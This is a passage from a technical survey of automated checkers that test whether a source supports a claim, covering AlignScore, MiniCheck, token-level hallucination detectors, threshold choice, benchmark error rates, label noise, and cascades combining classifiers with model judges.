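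AlignScore also had far more training data, 4.7 million examples adapted from seven kinds of task. In question-answering datasets, for example, the passage serves as the source, and a model turns the question and its answer into a claim. Many of these datasets contain no wrong answers, so AlignScore's developers had another model invent some. Wang and colleagues found that many of the invented answers were similar or identical to the correct ones, so supported claims were labeled "unsupported". They cleaned the data and kept about a tenth of it. With the same base model, the smaller set gave slightly better results (84.1 against 83.2).

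### MiniCheck learns from missing evidence

*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses the problem of combined facts through its training examples. One of its two methods for creating them starts with a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into simple facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document and the original claim form a training example labeled as supported.

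To create an unsupported example, the researchers drop one sentence from a pair and have GPT-4 write a new document. For the claim about Harrison's age, one document might contain his birth date and the album's release date, and the other only his birth date. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining sentences don't support the fact in some other way. Because the same claim appears with both documents, the classifier can't succeed by learning which claims sound plausible.

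The second method starts with documents written by people, which makes the examples more realistic. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and the researchers then delete the document's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, an automatic check determines which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The two methods produced 14,000 artificial examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI. The artificial examples mattered more; without them, the best classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

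To check the automatic labels, three of the study's authors examined 80 of the artificial examples and agreed on the right labels after discussion. The automatic labels were right for 80% of the examples from the first method and 78% from the second. The authors' answers before the discussion were right 85% and 88% of the time, so some of the examples were hard to judge.

### Detectors that mark individual words

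Token-level detectors score every token of the answer to show which part of a claim is wrong. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the output as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the token is more likely to be unsupported.

In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained such a detector on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 machine-written answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The detector receives the source, question and answer as one sequence, then joins neighbouring answer tokens that score above 0.5 into a passage it marks as unsupported. In one RAGTruth example, the source describes the third quartile as splitting off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%. The answer refers to the "highest 75%", and the annotators marked only those words.

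Locating an error is harder than detecting one. The larger version of LettuceDetect scored 79% for identifying answers with errors and 59% for marking the right characters, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. A detector of this type also can't mark a missing word. If an answer leaves out the "not" in "should not be given aspirin", the detector has to flag one of the remaining words, all of which are in the source.

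People labelled the errors in RAGTruth, but some detectors are trained on labels made by models. Luna, an earlier detector that Kovács and Recski describe, was trained on GPT-4's labels. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used a language model to write false answers with the unsupported tokens already labelled, which made it possible to train small detectors for Danish and Icelandic.

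*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from inside a large language model. It runs the model with and without the source documents and compares the internal representations of each answer token. If the documents make little difference to a token, that token may be unsupported. But once a supported name has appeared in an answer, later mentions may depend more on the earlier mention than on the documents, so CORTEX also tracks how information from the documents spreads through the preceding tokens. The method requires running the model but doesn't ask it for a verdict.

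### From a score to a verdict

The obvious threshold for turning these scores into verdicts is 0.5. In *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for AlignScore's best threshold on each of six datasets.

| Dataset | What AlignScore checked | Share with errors | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | single sentences from news summaries | 12% | 0.14 |
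| HaluEval questions | answers | 50% | 0.38 |
| HaluEval summaries | summaries | 50% | 0.66 |
| SummEval | news summaries | 18% | 0.80 |
| QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | news summaries | 52% | 0.80 |
| QAGS, XSum | news summaries | 51% | 0.94 |

A claim with a score of 0.5 would pass in the first two rows and fail in the other four. The subject of the texts can't be the only reason the thresholds differ, because FactCC, SummEval and the first QAGS set all use articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The labels probably matter too, since a strict definition of support calls for a high threshold. In SummEval and both QAGS sets, Lei and colleagues counted a summary as consistent only if it had the highest possible rating, so a small flaw was enough to fail it.

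The best single threshold across all six datasets was 0.74. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, it raised the average F1 score for the two verdicts from 0.55 to 0.83 on the first QAGS set but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.77 on FactCC. To choose a threshold for new material, a team needs a sample of claims from that material, labeled by people who apply the team's own standard.

Some classifiers depend less on the choice of threshold. In the *MiniCheck* tests, choosing a threshold for each dataset raised SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy from 62.1% to 71.3%, but the paper's own best classifier improved only from 74.7% to 75.1%. A comparison at a fixed threshold of 0.5 can therefore reflect both how classifiers scale their scores and how well they separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

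A badly chosen threshold can also ruin a test. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* compared a small entailment model with three prompted language models on 2,035 scientific claims. The entailment model scored five source sentences for each claim. The researchers added up its entailment probabilities to get E and its contradiction probabilities to get C, with more weight for more relevant sentences, and calculated

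support = E / (E + C).

The claim counted as supported if the result was at least 0.52, as contradicted if it was at most 0.48, and as lacking enough evidence only if it fell in between. Suppose all five sentences are irrelevant, and each gets 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. With equal weights, the result is 0.02/0.03 = 0.67, so the claim counts as supported.

The researchers left out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences couldn't outweigh a relevant one. They chose the threshold using 166 claims, each either supported or contradicted. But half of the claims in the main test had the label "not enough evidence", which this rule almost never gives. A classifier that never gave that label could score at most 0.54 on the study's measure, the mean F1 for the three labels, even if it labeled every other claim correctly. The entailment model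 scored 0.32, so it clearly made other errors too. The language models scored 0.64 to 0.79, but the comparison shows little about how well the entailment model would do with a sensible rule.

### Is an entailment model a model judge?

The argument for treating these classifiers as something other than a model as judge is that they are narrow. A trained classifier needs no prompt and has fixed parameters, so a team can store a copy and get the same scores years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw the commercial model behind a prompted judge. The classifiers are also fast. Kovács and Recski report checking 30 to 60 answers per second on a single graphics processor. With the simpler version of SummaC, a reader can also see which source sentence produced each score.

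Lei and colleagues show how much a prompt can change the task. They ask GPT-4 to label claims with the same three labels an entailment model uses, but instruct it to accept a claim whose only error is someone's age. The claim that Harrison was 29 would therefore pass. Nobody can add such an exception to a trained classifier with a line of text, but its training labels could contain a similar one, which would be much harder to find.

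Those labels often come from large models, so a classifier trained on them may repeat those models' mistakes. A classifier can also be unpredictable even though its parameters are fixed. When Wang and colleagues removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct claim, the claim's AlignScore rating dropped from 0.98 to 0.02. Anyone can inspect the scores, but the parameters don't show why this one dropped.

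Size no longer separates entailment models from models prompted as judges either. The T5 classifier in *TRUE* is larger than many models now used as judges. Oomen and colleagues compare their system with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later checker with 7 billion parameters.

Whether an entailment model is a real alternative to a model judge depends on why someone wants to avoid the judge. If the reason is cost, reproducibility or sensitivity to prompts, it is, even if GPT-4 labelled its training data. Self-preference is also less of a concern because the classifier writes no text that it could favour, though it could have learned GPT-4's preferences from the labels. If the aim is a second opinion with independent errors, someone has to compare the classifier's errors with the judge's, because the classifier's design doesn't show whether they are independent.

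### Do classifiers and judges fail on the same claims?

Few studies have compared entailment models with model judges. *VersionRAG* (2025) reports one of the larger comparisons, in which both graded the same 17,377 answers to questions about software. They disagreed on 4,926 answers. The judge accepted 4,521 that the entailment model rejected, and the reverse happened 405 times.

The researchers then checked 306 answers by hand and estimated that the judge was wrong about 2.5% of the answers it accepted, or at most about 420 in the whole set. Even if the entailment model had rejected all of these, more than 90% of the 4,521 disputed answers would have been correct. The 2.5% estimate is imprecise, but even at the upper end of its wide margin of error, that share would be above 80%. The two methods therefore made very different errors, mostly because the entailment model made many more. Using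 it to find the judge's mistakes would have meant reading at least ten disputed answers, on average, for each mistake.

However, the test was stricter than a source check, which only requires the source to entail the claim. The test required each answer and its reference answer to entail each other, so a correct answer with an extra detail could fail.

*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) compared a small classifier with three large models at sorting product reviews by sentiment. Only about 24% of the small model's errors overlapped with those of each large model. This suggests that small and large models can fail on different texts, but deciding whether a review is positive is much simpler than checking a claim. The "decision models" described earlier made mostly the same errors as language models, but that comparison covered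 only cases that one of them had got confidently wrong.

An entailment model would be most useful where large models have a known weakness as judges. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found that the errors large models missed most often were added facts that were true but absent from the source. The models detected 88.1% of added facts that were counterfactual, which suggests that they missed the true ones because those matched information the models had already learned.

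A small classifier stores fewer facts than a large language model, so it might catch more true statements that the source doesn't contain. *MiniCheck* trains for this, and many of its examples pair a claim with a document that has lost the supporting evidence. But GPT-4 helped decide which documents no longer supported the claim, and it may have overlooked missing evidence for facts stored from its own training. A direct test would take true statements that a source doesn't contain, select the ones that a model judge accepts as supported, and count how many the classifier rejects.

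## How often are entailment models wrong, and on which claims?

Most published error rates for these classifiers come from one benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* assembled from 11 earlier datasets. Each item has a claim, one or more source documents, and a label for whether the documents support the claim. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled all the datasets. The test set has 29,320 claims, of which 22,832 are supported. More than half of the test claims come from one dataset, RAGTruth, so the benchmark's overall score is the unweighted mean of balanced accuracy on the 11 datasets.

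The best systems on the leaderboard score about 79.5. *GauntletScore* reports that nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter checker from Bespoke Labs, had the highest average on 15 November 2026. The paper's own system, which combines three models and is sold by its developers, scored 79.51 (95% interval 78.47 to 80.53). The top five published systems are within one point of each other, so their order means little.

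The table compares nimble-v4-max and a related 9-billion-parameter model with MiniCheck-7B, an entailment model from 2024. The MiniCheck-7B scores come from tests by Yin and colleagues.

| Dataset | Claims | Unsupported | MiniCheck-7B | nimble-v4 (9B) | nimble-v4-max (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 3,702 | 731 | 59.1 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 558 | 57 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
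| TofuEval-MediaSum (interview summaries) | 726 | 172 | 75.9 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| ClaimVerify (answers from AI search engines) | 1,088 | 299 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 75.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 558 | 273 | 77.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT (ChatGPT answers) | 1,566 | 1,190 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank (council meeting summaries) | 772 | 150 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
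| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 358 | 247 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| REVEAL (steps in a model's reasoning) | 1,710 | 1,310 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 1,911 | 790 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| RAGTruth (summaries and answers) | 16,371 | 1,269 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 90.5 |
| Average | | | 77.5 | 77.8 | 79.5 |

MiniCheck-7B scores almost the same as the newer 9B checker and only two points below the 27B one. RAGTruth alone accounts for about 40% of that two-point gap. The 8B checker that Yin and colleagues trained averages 78.4 by the same calculation. Smaller entailment models score lower, with the two small MiniCheck models at about 73 and AlignScore at about 70 on the benchmark's development set.

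General-purpose models do about as well as the specialised checkers. In Yin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 beat MiniCheck-7B by 0.8 points on average. That average leaves out RAGTruth, because the published GPT-4.1 figures for it duplicate those for LFQA. *GauntletScore* reports a score of 79.6 for an unnamed frontier model tested by itself on 2,992 of the claims.

### Hard claims or doubtful labels?

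The six leading published systems score between 59 and 61 on ExpertQA, where guessing would score 50. Either the claims are very hard or many of the labels are wrong.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, searched for bad labels in 1,749 claims from the 11 datasets and three others. Four language models checked every claim. When a model disagreed with the human label, three model judges examined its reasoning. If they found no fault, two of the researchers read the claim and the source. They read 344 claims and judged that the model was wrong on only 68, the original label was wrong on 117 (6.7% of the whole sample), and the other 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depends on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club.

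The true shares are probably higher, because nobody reread the claims on which all four models agreed with the label. Seo and colleagues had also discarded about 42% of the original examples because a language model judged the claim unverifiable as written. One example was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

The doubtful labels were most common in the datasets with low scores. After the corrections and removals, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample, but only from 50 to 43 in the RAGTruth sample. This pattern is partly due to the method, because the human readers checked more claims from datasets where models often disagreed with the labels. Still, more labels changed from "unsupported" to "supported" than the other way, so some verdicts that the benchmark counts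 as false acceptances were correct.

Bad labels can't fully explain the ExpertQA scores unless they are much more common than Seo and colleagues found. Of 100 ExpertQA claims, 14 were ambiguous and at least 7 had the wrong label. A perfect checker would still score about 86% if it disagreed with the original labels on those 7 and on half of the ambiguous claims.

Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck-7B dropped from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The drop may exaggerate MiniCheck-7B's weakness. Language models flagged the suspect labels, so a wrong label that only MiniCheck-7B contradicted stayed in the data.

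### Equal scores with different errors

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a checker accepts or rejects too many claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined two GPT models and three versions of MiniCheck on the benchmark's development set. The table gives these checkers' average error rates and adds AlignScore for comparison. The averages cover 14 datasets because Godbole and Jia treat the four parts of RAGTruth separately.

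| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.1% | 12.1% | 76.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 30.6% | 16.0% | 76.7% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24.4% | 29.0% | 73.3% |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | 30.6% | 23.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.7% | 21.0% | 72.2% |
| AlignScore | 37.3% | 21.6% | 70.5% |

Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and MiniCheck-7B errs at these average rates. It would accept 31 of the unsupported claims and 756 of the supported ones. Only 4% of the accepted claims would be unsupported, compared with 10% of all claims in the report, so an acceptance would be fairly informative. It would also reject 213 claims, but 144 of those, about two-thirds, would be supported.

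Error rates vary widely between datasets. MiniCheck-7B accepted 69.5% of the unsupported claims on AggreFact-CNN but only 13.7% on WiCE. On ExpertQA, it had almost the same balanced accuracy as GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted more of the unsupported claims (47% versus 33%) and MiniCheck-7B rejected more of the supported ones (47% versus 32%).

The two checkers also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia calculated the share of claims flagged as unsupported by at least one checker that were flagged by both. It was below 65% on 9 of the 14 datasets and below 50% on 5. A developer collecting examples of a system's errors would therefore get a different set depending on which checker they used.

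*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a similar contrast between newer systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text, on 495 development claims. Their balanced accuracies were 73.8% and 73.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepted 28, a statistically significant difference. The published rates imply that Jev rejected 54 of the 297 supported claims and Astra 79. Astra is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants to stop unsupported claims, though it cost 187 times as much per claim.

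The two systems misjudged 66 claims in common, about three times as many as if their errors were independent, though some of these claims are probably mislabeled.

### Misjudging whole systems

Developers often use a checker to estimate how many unsupported claims a system writes, but the checker's errors on individual claims may not cancel out in that estimate. In TofuEval-MediaSum, human annotators found that 19% to 20% of the sentences from each of six summarisers were unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates ranged from 6% to 13%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's from 30% to 36%. Both checkers had a balanced accuracy of 69% on this dataset.

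The gap widens when a single unsupported sentence makes a whole summary fail. One summariser's failure rate was 49% based on human labels, 19% based on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 79% based on MiniCheck-RoBERTa's. A developer using GPT-4 Turbo would conclude that the summariser needed little more work, while one using MiniCheck-RoBERTa would conclude that it was unusable.

Comparisons between systems were more reliable. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged an average of 26% of system pairs and MiniCheck-7B an average of 20%, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that the labels showed. No checker reversed a significant difference.

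A team can reduce the error in such estimates by labelling some claims from one system and adjusting the checker's threshold until its estimate matches the human one. On RAGTruth's web questions, this cut MiniCheck-7B's average error for the other five systems from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy instead raised the error to 20.2 points. That threshold can produce many false alarms when few claims are unsupported, so it may give a poor estimate of their number even if it is useful for finding them.

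### Copied words and heavy paraphrase

Godbole and Jia also measured each claim's overlap with its source, defined as the share of the claim's two-word sequences that appear there. In summaries and long answers, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap, so they are more likely to miss a wrong detail in a sentence mostly copied from the source. They also rejected supported claims with little overlap, such as accurate paraphrases, more often than those that stayed close to the source's wording.

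The table gives an invented example of each of five difficulties.

| Difficulty | Source | Claim | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The council voted not to renew the contract. | The council voted to renew the contract. | unsupported |
| Changed qualifier | The drug may help some patients. | The drug helps patients. | unsupported |
| Swapped roles | Rovers beat Albion 2–1. | Albion beat Rovers 2–1. | unsupported |
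| Arithmetic | 1,200 members voted yes and 800 voted no. | Two thirds of the votes were yes. | unsupported |
| Scattered evidence | Page 1: Dr Osei led the trial. Page 9: The leader of the trial resigned in May. | Dr Osei resigned in May. | supported |

Negations, changed qualifiers and swapped roles alter only a few words, so they often produce unsupported claims with high overlap. Godbole and Jia don't give a separate rate for each type, so the closest available figure is the detection rate of about one half.

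*GauntletScore* provides some evidence on swapped roles. One of its three models, used alone, caught 21 of the 57 unsupported AggreFact-CNN summaries, while the full system caught 33. Most of the additional errors it caught were swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer whom the article never names. AggreFact-CNN treats a summary of about three sentences as one claim. In eight cases, the full system succeeded because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting claims made little difference in the *MiniCheck* tests, but it seems to help when a long claim contains a single wrong detail. AI agents, not people, classified these errors.

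The best evidence on arithmetic comes from CoverBench, a dataset in which many claims require calculations from tables. In Yin and colleagues' tests on it, MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with 71% for the version of their own checker that writes out its reasoning and 77% for GPT-4.1. Adding a simple rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source may not fix this weakness. Where such a rule decided the verdict in *GauntletScore*, it rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones.

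### Evidence in distant parts of a source

Scattered evidence is a particular problem for checkers that read a long source in chunks. Godbole and Jia measured the effect of chunking by running MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and on chunks of about 500 tokens. Chunking raised the share of supported claims it rejected from 16.0% to 20.5%, and lowered the share of unsupported claims it accepted from 30.6% to 27.7%. The effect was largest on WiCE, where false rejections rose from 15.7% to 35.7%.

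A test to confirm that distance was the cause used claims that shared more wording with the whole document than with any single chunk. Chunking changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10% of these claims on 8 of 11 datasets. It caused the opposite change for less than 5% of them on every dataset.

Longer sources are also harder for models that read the whole text. By itself, the first of *GauntletScore*'s three models scored 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of at least 800 words. The mix of datasets changes with length, so length may not explain the whole drop.

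Hover, a dataset of claims that need several facts to verify, should be a more direct test, but its labels or the supplied evidence may be at fault. In Yin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 52% on it, no better than guessing, while MiniCheck-7B scored 51% and none of the other checkers exceeded 56%. Seo and colleagues, who corrected some of the Hover labels, found that MiniCheck-7B did much worse than o1 on Hover and CoverBench. Training a small checker on artificial examples that require several steps of reasoning improved its results on such claims.

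### Adding errors one step at a time

Some checkers score an answer instead of giving a yes or no, and the score should fall as the answer gets worse. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested this with 100 questions from Google searches and their known answers. A language model paraphrased each answer, then produced four versions with more and more of the facts altered. One original answer says Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. The first altered version gives the date as 5 August 1776, and the second as 5 August 1781. The third also calls the federal holiday "an unofficial event", and the fourth says the colonies left Spanish rule.

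Gharsallah and colleagues compared three methods. The first asked one of six language models for a score. The second, a widely used evaluation tool called RAGAS, used GPT-4o-mini to split the answer and the reference into claims and compare them. The third also used a language model to split the texts into claims, but used a small entailment model to compare them.

| Method | Correlation with the level of alteration | Agreement with the correct order |
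|---|---|---|
| Prompted judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting plus an entailment model | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

A value of −1 is ideal in both columns, since scores should fall as errors accumulate. The prompted judges' scores also fell, but they tracked the errors less closely. RAGAS scores fell from 1 for the paraphrase to about 0.2 for the worst version. Llama 3.3 70B allows the fairest comparison because it appears in two of the methods. Its correlation was −0.74 when it was the judge and −0.83 when it only split the text and the entailment model did the comparing.

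The test favours methods that count claims, because each version differs from the previous one in how many facts are wrong. A judge that gave a very low score after the first serious error would correlate less strongly, even if its verdicts were sensible. The better ordering in the last column is harder to explain this way. However, the judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025. The methods also compared each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than finding the evidence in a long source.

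### Claims that answer the question

An average error rate gives every claim equal weight. But if someone asks "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", an error about the ambulance fee matters more than one about the cost of hospital treatment. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to 85 questions about misleading information on social media. Annotators labelled each claim as answering the question directly, adding related information, or being irrelevant.

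Niwa and colleagues tested six prompted language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave them text from the web page that the annotators had used. All six were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points and was statistically significant for three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but scored only 67.0% on direct answers. The mix of supported and unsupported claims was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. The questions come from rumours, which sources may address less plainly than background facts, but the study didn't test this explanation. It also didn't include any entailment classifiers, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

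The four smaller models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, did worse when they were also shown the question and the full answer. One of them labeled 54% of claims as supported when given each claim with only the deciding passage, and 93% when the surrounding answer was added. The prompt included an instruction to use that answer only to work out what words like "it" referred to.

Training a checker to read the preceding sentences can apparently prevent errors on claims that depend on them. Yin and colleagues trained an 8B checker this way. On such claims from summaries of council meetings, its balanced accuracy was 92%, compared with 74% for MiniCheck-7B, which judges each sentence alone. The test labels were the unanimous verdicts of four language models, three of which had also labelled some of the checker's training data, so part of its lead may come from having learned to agree with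 those three models.

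## How should checks be combined, and what can be reported from them?

Each kind of check tests one narrow thing, so a pipeline has to run several in order. An invented example of a claim to check is "Osei and Lund (2021) found that the drug cut heart attacks by 12% and was 'well tolerated'." Software can answer four questions about this claim before a person reads it.

| Question | Method | If yes | If no |
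|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | catalogue lookup | open it | a person searches by hand |
| Does it contain "well tolerated"? | exact match after normalising | go on | a person sees the closest passage, with the differing words marked |
| Does it give 12% for heart attacks? | value match plus labels | go on | a person looks for a calculation |
| Does the passage entail the claim? | entailment model or model judge | accept | a person decides |

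The checks that take the least work come first, and a program has to find a paper before searching it. A claim that passes one of the first three checks still needs the next one. In the paper, "well tolerated" could describe the placebo and 12% could be the fall in strokes, when the claim is about something else. A team that skips the last check can report that the quotation and the number are in the paper, but not that the paper supports the claim.

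Some claims will stay unresolved, for example when nobody can get hold of the paper, and these need their own line in the results.

False rejections add up when checks run in sequence. If four independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of supported claims, people will have to read almost 19% of supported claims. A check that catches little may therefore not be worth running. For example, the number rule in *GauntletScore* rejected supported and unsupported claims at almost the same rate, so it achieved almost nothing overall.

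### Narrowing the search before calling a model

A method that takes little compute can also reduce how much text a more compute-intensive one has to process. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) tried to find quotations from the official record of the US Congress in automatic transcripts of the same debates. The wording often differs slightly, for instance "U.S." in one and "United States" in the other. The test transcript had 2,800 sentences, or about 120,000 tokens.

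Six models from Google and OpenAI searched for slightly altered quotations, first in the whole transcript and then only in a short stretch picked out by a fuzzy-matching program. Narrowing the search raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points, and the weaker models improved most. It also cut the average search time from 16 seconds to 8 and the cost of a correct answer from 5.5 cents to 0.45 cents. For verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends not using a model.

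Fuzzy matching is safer for choosing which passage to give a model than as a final test of a quotation. If it gives a high score to a sentence that lacks the word "not", the model can still detect the difference. But if it chooses the wrong passage, the model never receives the right one. This error is more likely with paraphrases than with the lightly altered quotations in this test. The test measured only whether the models found the right place.

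### Asking for two verdicts

A pipeline can use two systems for the entailment step and combine their verdicts. For their 495 claims, do Rosario and Atef published enough detail about the decision model Jev and GPT-6 Astra to work out how different rules for combining the verdicts would have done.

| Rule | Unsupported claims accepted (of 198) | Supported claims rejected (of 297) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 46 | 54 |
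| Astra alone | 28 | 79 |
| Accept only if both accept | 24 | 91 |
| Reject only if both reject | 50 | 42 |

Requiring both Astra and Jev to accept a claim stops only four more unsupported claims than Astra does alone, and it rejects 12 more supported ones. Jev accepts 46 unsupported claims, and Astra accepts 24 of those, or 52%, compared with 14% of all unsupported claims. If the two systems erred independently, they would both accept only about 6 or 7. A team that adds a second check therefore has to measure that check's error rate on claims that passed the first.

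*GauntletScore* is closer to the lenient rule. Its engine has three "readers", all commercial models, and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree on it. Readers A and B are decision models that read every claim. Reader C, a slower and more expensive general-purpose model, reads a claim unless A and B both find it supported with high confidence. C read 80% of the 29,320 test claims. A and B settled the other 5,911 without it, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right.

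On the full test set, the engine's balanced accuracy was 1.66 points higher than Reader A's (95% interval 0.80 to 2.53) and 2.17 points higher than Reader B's (1.29 to 3.06). Without AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries on which the engine did unusually well, those leads shrank to 0.90 and 1.32 points. The developers tested Reader C alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
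|---|---|---|---|
| Whole engine | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |

The engine leads Reader C by 0.37 points, a statistical tie (interval −0.66 to 1.37). Much of its gain over A and B may come from using C's answers. The engine rejects fewer supported claims than C but misses more unsupported ones, and it stores every reader's answer. Because it combines models, however, it is not an alternative to using a model.

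### Sending only the doubtful claims to an expensive model

Do Rosario and Atef also tested a cascade in which Jev returns a probability p that the claim is supported. If the larger of p and 1 − p reaches a threshold, the pipeline keeps Jev's verdict. Otherwise, it sends the claim to Astra.

| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
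| Jev alone | 73.3 | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Astra alone | 73.8 | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, 30% of claims to Astra | 74.1 | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Only Jev's errors to Astra | 82.9 | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade costs a third as much as Astra, and the sample is too small to tell their accuracies apart. But most of the saving doesn't depend on Jev's confidence. Sending a random 31% of claims to Astra cost $2.81 and gave an accuracy of 73.4, which is also statistically indistinguishable from Astra's. Routing by Jev's confidence falls well short of perfect routing (last row) because the confidence is much better at separating supported from unsupported claims (an AUROC of 0.87) than at separating Jev's right verdicts from its wrong ones (0.72).

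A cascade also never rechecks confident errors. Rechecking them might not help much, because the language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* often repeated a decision model's confident errors.

Choosing a cascade's threshold on the same claims used to score it can make the cascade look better than it is. When Do Rosario and Atef did this with 495 claims, accuracy appeared to be 75.8 and the cost $1.62. The figures in the table come from choosing the threshold on some of the claims and scoring the others. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) likewise warns that a cascade can easily overfit a small human audit if someone sets its thresholds after seeing the final results.

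Cheap models can also replace the expensive one altogether. *GauntletScore* summarises one such method, RAIM (Onofri and Di Pietro, 2026), which combines ten open-weight judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters, using weights learned from labelled examples. On eight benchmarks, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's, at about 1/64 of the price.

A team can send doubtful claims to people instead of to a better model. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ranks the verdicts of a judge panel by estimated risk. Keeping the lowest-risk 80% raised accuracy on the kept items by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and keeping the lowest-risk half raised it by 12.2. People must then review the rest, so the gain depends on how much they have time to read.

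### What the flags and passes mean

Readers A and B each accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a checker with those rates processes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported.

| | Passes | Flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 801 | 99 | 900 |
| Unsupported | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Total | 834 | 166 | 1,000 |

A reviewer would find 67 unsupported claims by reading the 166 flagged ones, but only about 17 by reading 166 at random. Deleting those 67 leaves 933 claims, of which 33 (3.5%) are unsupported. That is a clear improvement on the original 10%, but it doesn't justify calling the text "verified".

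With only 10 unsupported claims in the 1,000, about 7 of the checker's 116 flags would be right.

### Correcting the pass rate

People who compare systems usually want the true share of supported claims, p. The checker gives only its pass rate, q, which is 83.4% here although p is 90%. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that pass (0.89), and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags (0.67). Passes are either correct or false acceptances, so

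q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with p gives

q = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and therefore

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, p = (0.834 + 0.67 − 1) / (0.89 + 0.67 − 1) = 0.504 / 0.56 = 0.90.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening test results in an epidemiology journal in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. They also show that the raw pass rate is too high for bad systems and too low for good ones. For this checker, the raw rate is right only when 75% of claims are supported. Because the denominator is 0.56, two systems whose true rates are 10 points apart appear only 5.6 points apart. The correction restores the full difference, but it also turns every one-point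 error in q into a 1.8-point error.

### Borrowed error rates

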